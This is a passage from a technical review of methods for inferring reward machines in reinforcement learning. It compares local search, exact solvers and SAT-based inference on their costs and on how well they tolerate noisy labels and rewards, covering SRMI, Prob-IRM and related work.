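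The diagnosis supports choosing the criterion according to what is hidden from the agent. The crafting results are evidence against using the predictive objective when the agent sees everything except its own progress, but they are not evidence that SAT-based inference would provide a better memory when past events determine what the agent will find next.

### What makes each method expensive

One step of local search runs every neighboring machine over all the traces, so doubling the data doubles the time, and going from five states to ten multiplies the work by 4.5. The time per step doesn't grow exponentially in either case, but these figures don't indicate how many steps the search needs to find a good machine.

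The formula for SAT-based inference also grows in proportion to the data and roughly with the square of the number of states, but solving it can take time exponential in its size. The exact models of the predictive objective have the same problem. For the largest cookie sets and ten states, the mixed integer model needs about 4.9 million constraints just to link the states at neighboring nodes of the prefix tree to the transition table.

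| | Local search on the predictive objective | Exact solver on the predictive objective | SAT-based inference of the smallest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More data** | Each step takes proportionally longer | Larger model, which may take exponentially longer to solve | Larger formula, but JIRP includes only episodes that contradict its machine |
| **More labels** | Proportionally more neighbors | More transitions to decide | More transitions to decide |
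| **More states** | Neighbors grow with the square of the number of states | Exponentially more machines to rule out | The same, and one formula for every smaller size first |
| **When time runs out** | Returns the best machine so far | Returns the best machine so far, often with a bound | Has shown only which sizes are too small |

In a SAT-based learner, encoding the problem can take longer than solving it, even though solving has the higher worst-case complexity. When Shehab and colleagues reduced the number of negative examples in their SAT problems, the whole procedure became orders of magnitude faster. The solver itself became somewhat faster, but most of the gain came from encoding fewer examples. When such a learner is slow, it therefore helps to check whether encoding or solving is the bottleneck.

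Longer traces also slow the learner down. In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' experiments on a crafting task called Book, the logic-based learner took 191 seconds on average when the agent explored with skills it had already learned, and 529 seconds when it explored with random single actions. The learner solved about the same number of learning problems in both cases, and the final machines had five states each, but random exploration produced successful traces averaging 33 labels instead of about 21. When the learner started from a single successful trace instead of the ten shortest from a larger collection, it ran out of time in every version of the crafting world.

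Complete labels become a problem when several events can happen at once. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also used a world of moving balls in six colors, where the label lists the colors of all balls the agent is touching. In the simplest task, the agent has to touch a red ball and then a green one. Their logic-based learner can write each transition as a formula, such as "red", so it needs two transitions. A machine that lists complete labels needs 64, one for each of the 32 color combinations that include red and each of the 32 that include green. JIRP, DeepSynth and local search all use complete labels, and all ran out of time on the harder tasks in this world. The logic-based learner took a few seconds, although on those tasks it could also build on machines it had learned for simpler ones.

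Reusing machines reduces the number of states. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues let one machine call another, much as a program calls a function, so a machine for Book can call the machines for making paper and leather. They prove that an equivalent single machine can need exponentially more states as the calls nest more deeply. In the experiments, learning these hierarchies took at most a few minutes per task, even where learning an informative single machine was not feasible. However, someone has to supply a series of suitable simpler tasks and specify how deeply each task's calls are nested.

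### Is local search only a matter of tuning?

These results also bear on Wu and colleagues' reason for not testing local search, which was that its runtime and quality depend only on its tuning. They are right about the runtime. A search with a limit of 100 steps runs for all 100, whether it finds its best machine at step 3 or step 93. The runtime alone therefore reveals little about the method, so the 347.5 seconds on the crafting task deserve little weight.

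In the four-solver comparison, local search with restarts had the same time limit throughout, but the quality of its solutions still depended on the task, the amount of data and the size of the machine. With a limit of five states, it matched the best score on every symbol set. With a limit of ten, its mean score on the smallest two-keys sets was about 54% above the best (lower is better).

Local search runs candidate machines directly over the traces, as a person checking a machine by hand would. Wu and colleagues also group it with methods that turn inferring an automaton into a more demanding mathematical problem, but this description fits integer programming and hidden Markov models better.

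The amount of data would not have ruled out a test either. Their largest experiment used about 2.25 million steps, a little over twice the largest sets that Toro Icarte and colleagues gave their local search. The experiment proposed earlier, which trains the same agent with each method's machine, could let local search run for as long as state merging took and repeat the search from several random starts. It would also need to include SAT-based inference, since neither the four-solver comparison nor the crafting experiments ran it against local search on a partially observable task.

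## Tolerance of noisy labels and rewards

The solver comparison and the crafting experiments used detectors that never made mistakes and rewards that followed a fixed rule. Outside a simulator, a camera can miss a cookie, and the reward for the same delivery can vary slightly from day to day. Reward errors do the most harm to a method that must reproduce every reward, while detector errors harm both that method and the predictive objective.

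### Random environments, rewards and detectors

An environment can be random even if every label and reward is correct. In the cookie task, the cookie appears in a random room and 5% of the agent's moves fail, but the labels still match what happened. This randomness does little harm to JIRP, which has to reproduce the rewards for the labels that occurred, not predict which labels will occur. It also does little harm to the predictive objective, which allows several labels to follow the same situation. A failed move in the hallway usually adds another "hallway" label, which compression removes. The state-merging method by Wu and colleagues, however, fails when outcomes are random.

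Reward noise means that the same events earn different rewards. Corazza, Gavran and Neider use a mining task as an example in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*. An agent has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to a market, where the price depends on the ore's purity and market fluctuations. The labels are correct, but they don't determine the exact reward.

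Label noise occurs when the detectors miss an event, such as the agent pressing the button, or report one that never happened. It is the most harmful of the three for a reward machine used as memory, because the machine changes state only in response to labels. If the detector misses the button press, the four-state cookie machine stays in $u_0$, the state for no cookie, and the agent goes back to the button.

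### Why exact consistency fails

The SAT encoding requires a machine to output exactly the reward in every stored trace. Suppose an agent brings coffee to the office twice, with the same labels each time, and earns 1.0 the first time and 0.9 the second. A deterministic machine passes through the same states both times, so it would have to output both 1.0 and 0.9 on the same transition. This is impossible with any number of states $k$, so a program that keeps raising $k$ until the formula is satisfiable would never stop.

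If the label sequences differ, a consistent machine may exist but be far too large. Suppose the agent makes 20 deliveries, each with a different number of uneventful steps between the coffee and the office, and earns 20 slightly different rewards. A state can output only one reward for "office", so the machine must be in a different state before each arrival. It therefore needs at least 20 states, rather than the two that would be enough without the noise, to count steps that have nothing to do with the reward.

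Label errors can have the same effects, or produce a small machine with the wrong rule. The following traces leave out steps without events:

| What happened | Recorded labels | Rewards | Consequence for the smallest consistent machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent brought coffee | coffee, office | 0, 1 | None, because the trace is correct |
| It arrived without coffee | office | 0 | None, because the trace is correct |
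| It brought coffee, but the detector missed it | office | 1 | No machine fits, because the same label earned 0 before |
| It brought coffee and mail, but the detector missed the coffee | mail, office | 0, 1 | The machine must treat mail as a substitute for coffee |

JIRP (Xu and colleagues) makes this worse by storing only episodes that contradict its current machine. Once the machine is correct, only episodes that contain errors can contradict it, so those are the only ones JIRP adds to its sample from then on.

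### Reward noise under the predictive objective

Reward noise doesn't affect the predictive score, because the score uses only labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues fill in the rewards afterwards by averaging, which removes most of the noise. If eating a cookie earned 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 50 cookies would typically be off by about 0.03. Q-learning also works with random rewards, so noise does no lasting harm to an agent that learns without these averages.

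The predictive objective would lose this advantage if the labels included the exact reward, because every slightly different amount would count as a different label. Including rewards is one way to make the reward machine remember facts that matter only for rewards. Rounding them to a few levels would avoid most of the problem, but someone would have to choose levels wider than the noise.

### What one false label costs

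Label noise is much more damaging because the score depends on which labels have ever followed a situation, not on how often they did. Suppose the cookie is in the green room, the machine is in $u_2$, and the agent leaves the hallway 1,000 times, entering each of the three rooms equally often. Three labels follow: orange, green with a cookie in view, and blue without one. On one further exit, the detector wrongly reports a cookie in the blue room. There are now four possible next labels, so each of the 1,001 exits adds $\ln 4$ to the score instead of $\ln 3$.

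A score based on frequencies would instead use

$$-\sum_{u,\sigma,\sigma'} n_{u,\sigma,\sigma'} \,\ln \frac{n_{u,\sigma,\sigma'}}{n_{u,\sigma}}$$

where $n_{u,\sigma,\sigma'}$ is the number of times that label $\sigma'$ followed label $\sigma$ in machine state $u$, and $n_{u,\sigma}$ is the total for all next labels. The 1,000 correct exits then become only slightly less predictable, and the false label costs $\ln 1001$ once.

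| | Score that counts possible labels | Score that uses frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 correct exits | $1{,}000 \ln 3 = 1{,}098.6$ | $1{,}000 \ln 3 = 1{,}098.6$ |
| With one false label | $1{,}001 \ln 4 = 1{,}387.7$ | $1{,}000 \ln 3 + 1{,}000 \ln 1.001 + \ln 1{,}001 = 1{,}106.5$ |
| **Increase** | **289.1** | **7.9** |

More data doesn't help if the score only counts possible labels. With 10,000 correct exits, the penalty for the same single error is about 2,878, compared with about 10 under the frequency-based score.

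Such a large penalty can mislead the search. A machine can avoid most of it by using an extra state to separate the exit with the false label from the others. A useful state that narrows the options from five to three on 100 exits reduces the penalty by only $100 \ln(5/3) = 51$. With a tight limit on the number of states, the best-scoring machine may therefore isolate the error and fail to record something the agent needs.

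If the errors continue, the score eventually stops distinguishing between machines. Suppose the detector can mistake any of the nine labels in the cookie task for any other. With enough data, every set contains all nine labels, and the one-state machine scores as well as the four-state machine. The frequency-based score would still rank the four-state machine higher as long as the detector is usually right.

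Compression increases the share of false labels. If the detector is wrong on one step in a thousand, a million steps of the cookie task contain about 1,000 false labels, most of them in the middle of a run of identical labels. Each of these splits its run in two, which adds the false label and a repeat of the run's label to the compressed trace. About 2% of the roughly 50,000 compressed labels are then false, compared with 0.1% before compression.

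### False labels during training

A false label can also interrupt training by triggering a search for a new machine, and the agent may lose its policy as a result. The program never removes the episode from its traces, so the error affects every later search.

False labels can't keep triggering searches forever with one machine, because each false label is added to the set it violated. A four-state machine with nine labels has 36 sets that can each hold nine labels, so at most 324 labels could trigger a search. But as the sets fill up, the check becomes useless for finding real gaps in the data. The filter DQRM uses when it shares experience between machine states also stops working, because it relies on the same sets to exclude impossible steps.

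Toro Icarte and colleagues write in their 2021 study that "it is unclear how to handle noise over the high-level detectors", and they suggest no remedy there.

The frequency-based score is an obvious candidate for one. Local search could use it with few changes, since the program already runs every candidate machine over the traces and would only have to count. The score would need a penalty for complexity, and a standard one, the Bayesian information criterion, would handle the false label in the example well. It adds half of $\ln n$ for each additional probability the model has to estimate, which is about 3.5 for 1,001 exits. An extra state that needs three or more new probabilities would add over 10 to the penalty and improve the rest of the score by at most 7.9, so the search would not add a state to explain the false label.

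The exact models would be harder to adapt. The mixed integer program can treat the logarithms as constants because a set has a small whole number of members, whereas a count can take any value up to the number of recorded steps.

Changing the score would also not correct the labels the agent receives while using the machine. A missed button press would still leave the machine in the wrong state. The score might favor transitions that help the machine recover, such as moving from $u_0$ to $u_2$ when the agent unexpectedly sees a cookie in the green room, but only if similar errors occurred in the traces.

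### Rewards within a known margin

Corazza and colleagues solve the problem of reward noise for SAT-based inference by no longer requiring an exact match. Their stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards for each pair of machine state and label, while its transitions remain deterministic. The learner must know a bound $\epsilon$ on how far a reward can be from its mean. In the formula, it replaces the exact reward with a real-valued variable $o_{u,\sigma}$ for the mean, and requires

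$$x_{w,u} \;\Rightarrow\; |o_{u,\sigma} - r| \le \epsilon$$

for every trace that continues $w$ with label $\sigma$ and reward $r$. If the 20 coffee deliveries earned between 0.9 and 1.1, a bound of 0.1 would let a two-state machine fit all of them with a mean of 1. The formula now contains arithmetic as well as logic, so Corazza and colleagues use Z3, a solver that handles both.

Their algorithm, SRMI, follows the same loop as JIRP with two additions. When an episode contradicts the current machine, the program first tries to fix the machine by shifting its mean rewards, and searches for a new structure only if that fails. It then re-estimates each mean as the midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards observed for that transition, using all recorded episodes that fit the machine. (For asymmetric noise, the means that guide the agent's learning are ordinary averages instead.)

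The second addition is needed because many means can satisfy the bound. If the noisiest reward varies by up to 45 around its mean, the solver could assign a mean of 40 to a reward that always lies between 0 and 1.

Corazza and colleagues prove that SRMI converges to a machine with the correct mean rewards, and therefore to an optimal policy, if the noise does not hide differences between mean rewards. Suppose one event earns between 0.1 and 0.2 and another between 0 and 1, with all values in each range equally likely. The noise bound is 0.5, so a single output with a mean of 0.5 is consistent with both events, although their true means are 0.15 and 0.5. The theorem excludes such cases, but it would allow ranges of 0.1 to 0.9 and 0 to 1, because both have a mean of 0.5 and the agent can still act optimally if the machine treats them alike.

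Corazza and colleagues tested SRMI in ten runs on each of two tasks, mining and farming. JIRP timed out on both because it kept fitting the noise with larger machines. They also compared SRMI with a simpler method, which replays the same episode several times, averages the rewards, and passes the averages to JIRP's solver. In the mining task, this method used 20 replays per counterexample and learned more slowly than SRMI. In the farming task, where crop conditions are random, it needed only five samples of each episode but got stuck because the same sequence of events rarely recurred. SRMI learned an optimal policy in both tasks. When they removed the noise, all three methods did equally well, so the added tolerance did not slow learning in these tasks.

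The results are good evidence that exact inference can tolerate bounded reward noise, but SRMI still assumes correct labels. If the detector misses the coffee, the reward for "office" is off by about 1, far outside a bound of 0.1, so either the machine needs more states or no machine fits. Like JIRP, SRMI would return the one-state machine for the cookie task.

### Correcting the labelling function

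*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) addresses label noise by having the agent start with uncertain estimates of which properties hold where and update them as it explores. To infer the machine, the algorithm adapts JIRP. JIRP can't process probabilities, so the algorithm first applies a threshold to turn each estimate into a definite label.

A better estimate can change the labels of episodes already stored, so the algorithm keeps two versions of the labelling function, one for generating the solver's examples and one with the best estimate so far. If the two differ too much, it restarts the inference. Verginis and colleagues prove that the algorithm infers the reward machine and eventually learns a policy that accomplishes the task.

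The approach makes sense when an error comes from not yet knowing the environment, because the agent can return to the same place and look again. It has to track repeated visits to each state, which is difficult when positions and speeds are continuous, since the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state.

### Letting some examples go unexplained

Another approach is to accept that some recorded traces are wrong. In a MaxSAT version of the problem, agreement with each trace would be an optional constraint with a weight. The objective would also have to penalize complexity, or the solver would add states until the reward machine fit every error.

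Prob-IRM applies this idea with a logic-programming system, ILASP, instead of a MaxSAT solver. Parac and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) and extended it in October 2026 in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, replacing tables of action values with neural networks so that it also works in continuous environments. ILASP looks for the machine that minimizes

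$$\text{length of the machine's rules} \;+\; \text{total penalty of the examples it fails to explain}$$

It still solves this problem exactly, so an exact solver can allow an imperfect fit. A local search could minimize the same score.

The learner needs a probability for each event, not just a detector's yes or no. Suppose 2 of the 108 squares in an office have a coffee machine, and the detector is right 99% of the time whether or not a square has one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reported coffee machine is real is 65%, because the other 106 squares can produce false alarms.

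The program then draws ten possible versions of each recorded trace, including each event with its estimated probability. If a successful trace has an 80% chance of containing coffee and certainly contains the office, about eight versions will be "coffee, office" and two just "office". Identical versions are merged into one example, and the penalty for failing to explain it grows with the number of versions merged. A machine that requires coffee therefore receives only a small penalty for the two versions without it. The program also gives successful, failed and unfinished traces equal total weight as groups, because an untrained agent rarely succeeds and its few successes would otherwise have little influence.

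JIRP raises the number of states until a machine fits. This would not work for Prob-IRM, because the solver could always return a small machine and accept the penalties for a poor fit. Prob-IRM therefore allows up to ten states from the start and relies on the penalty for long rules to keep the machine small.

### Acting on an uncertain machine state

Label noise also makes the current machine state uncertain while the agent acts. Prob-IRM gives the agent's network a probability $b_t(u)$ for every machine state, a method that Li and colleagues had already tested with handmade machines. If $P_t(\sigma)$ is the probability that the true label is $\sigma$, the update is

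$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u \in U}\;\sum_{\sigma:\,\delta_u(u,\sigma)=u'} P_t(\sigma)\, b_t(u)$$

After the doubtful report of coffee, the probabilities are about 35% for "no coffee yet" and 65% for "has coffee". The agent can take this into account, for example by visiting another coffee machine before going to the office.

But the update treats every report as new evidence. If the agent walks into a wall, stays on the same square for two more steps and gets the same report each time, the probability of having coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although the agent has learned nothing. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but say it had minimal practical effect in their experiments.

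The agent also needs a new rule for when to learn another machine, because a single contradiction may be a detector error. At the end of each episode, Prob-IRM takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine assigned to the actual outcome (success, failure or neither). It learns a new machine only when the average since the last update exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical probability below 55%. It also waits for a minimum number of episodes and keeps the old machine unless the new one has a better score. Averaging over several episodes would also suit the loop by Toro Icarte and colleagues.

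### How well Prob-IRM works

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three tasks in an office grid and three in which the agent must touch moving colored balls in a given order. They compared it with three other agents. The first used a perfect handmade machine and, like Prob-IRM, probabilities over machine states. The second used ISA, an earlier ILASP-based learner that assumes labels are correct and must explain every example. The third was PPO with an LSTM.

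The experiments used detectors with a "sensor confidence" of 100%, 90% or 80%. At 80%, one in five reported events is false, but the detector can still be right on far more than 80% of steps. With coffee on 2 of 108 squares, for example, a detector reaches 80% confidence if it is right on about 99.5% of steps, which still means two or three errors in a 500-step episode. In the main experiments, only the detectors for the first required event were noisy.

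| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | PPO with LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee | Solved at every noise level | Good without noise, much worse with it | Never reached the goal consistently |
| Fetch coffee and mail | Solved at every noise level | Good without noise, even worse with it than on coffee alone | Failed |
| Visit four places in order | Solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Good without noise, did not converge with it | Failed |
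| Touch three colors in order | Solved at every noise level | Good without noise, much worse with it | Much slower |
| Touch three colors, partly in any order | Solved at every noise level | Worse with noise | Slower, but solved it |
| Touch four colors in order | Solved at every noise level | Failed even without noise | No progress |

Prob-IRM usually performed nearly as well as the agent with the perfect machine, though it took longer in the office environment because it first had to learn its own machine. The comparison with ISA shows that tolerance of label noise matters, except on the four-color task. Parac and colleagues attribute ISA's failure there to their training setup, which gave it many contradictory examples at once and made it time out, so that failure is weak evidence about the effect of noise.

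With noise in all the relevant detectors, Prob-IRM outperformed the perfect handmade machine on the coffee task. A false coffee report and a false office report can together take the handmade machine to its final state, so the estimated probability of having finished rises during the episode and can end it too early. The learned machine was slower to reach that state. A machine that describes the task correctly may therefore not be the best one to use when labels are unreliable.

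With detectors at 80%, the agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. If each of five required events has a probability of 80%, only about a third of the sampled traces contain all five. On the four-place task, the solver used an average of 0.2% of the training time with perfect detectors and 27% with detectors at 80%, where the worst run reached 75%.

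Prob-IRM also loses a guarantee by tolerating errors. ISA provably reaches a correct machine, but Prob-IRM can switch back and forth between two wrong ones even without noise. Suppose that reaching either A or B completes a task. If the penalty for a second rule is larger than the penalty for ignoring the rarer of the two examples, the solver returns a machine for A alone, then one for B alone once B has become more common, and keeps alternating. Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because each switch requires more new traces than the last. In their example, the hundredth machine would require about 500 million.

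Prob-IRM also retains the main weakness of reward-based criteria under partial observability. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can enter only after getting coffee. Every trace that reaches the office therefore succeeds, so the learned machine would contain only the office, without the coffee.

### Was Prob-IRM the first?

Parac and colleagues call Prob-IRM the first method to directly learn and use reward machines with a noisy labelling function. The claim depends on the word "directly", because Verginis and colleagues presented an algorithm for inferring a reward machine from uncertain properties in April 2022, two years before the first version of Prob-IRM. Parac and colleagues describe that work as the most similar to theirs.

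Verginis and colleagues convert uncertainty into definite labels before they infer the reward machine, while Prob-IRM keeps it in the weights of the examples. Prob-IRM introduced a new way of learning reward machines from noisy labels, but it was not the first method to learn them from such labels.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares local search with exact inference under the same noise. Toro Icarte and colleagues do not describe any detector errors in their four-solver comparison. Corazza and colleagues tested only SAT-based and neural methods, and Parac and colleagues tested neither local search nor a SAT-based learner.

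A direct test could randomly change 0.1%, 1% or 5% of the labels in traces from the three-room tasks, then run local search with the original predictive score and with a frequency-based one. An exact solver would use the same two scores on sets of traces small enough for it to finish. An agent would then learn a policy with each machine, once with correct labels and once with noisy ones, to separate the damage noise does to the search from the damage it does when the agent uses the machine as memory. If the worked example is a good guide, longer traces should make the machines found with the original score worse and those found with the frequency-based score better.
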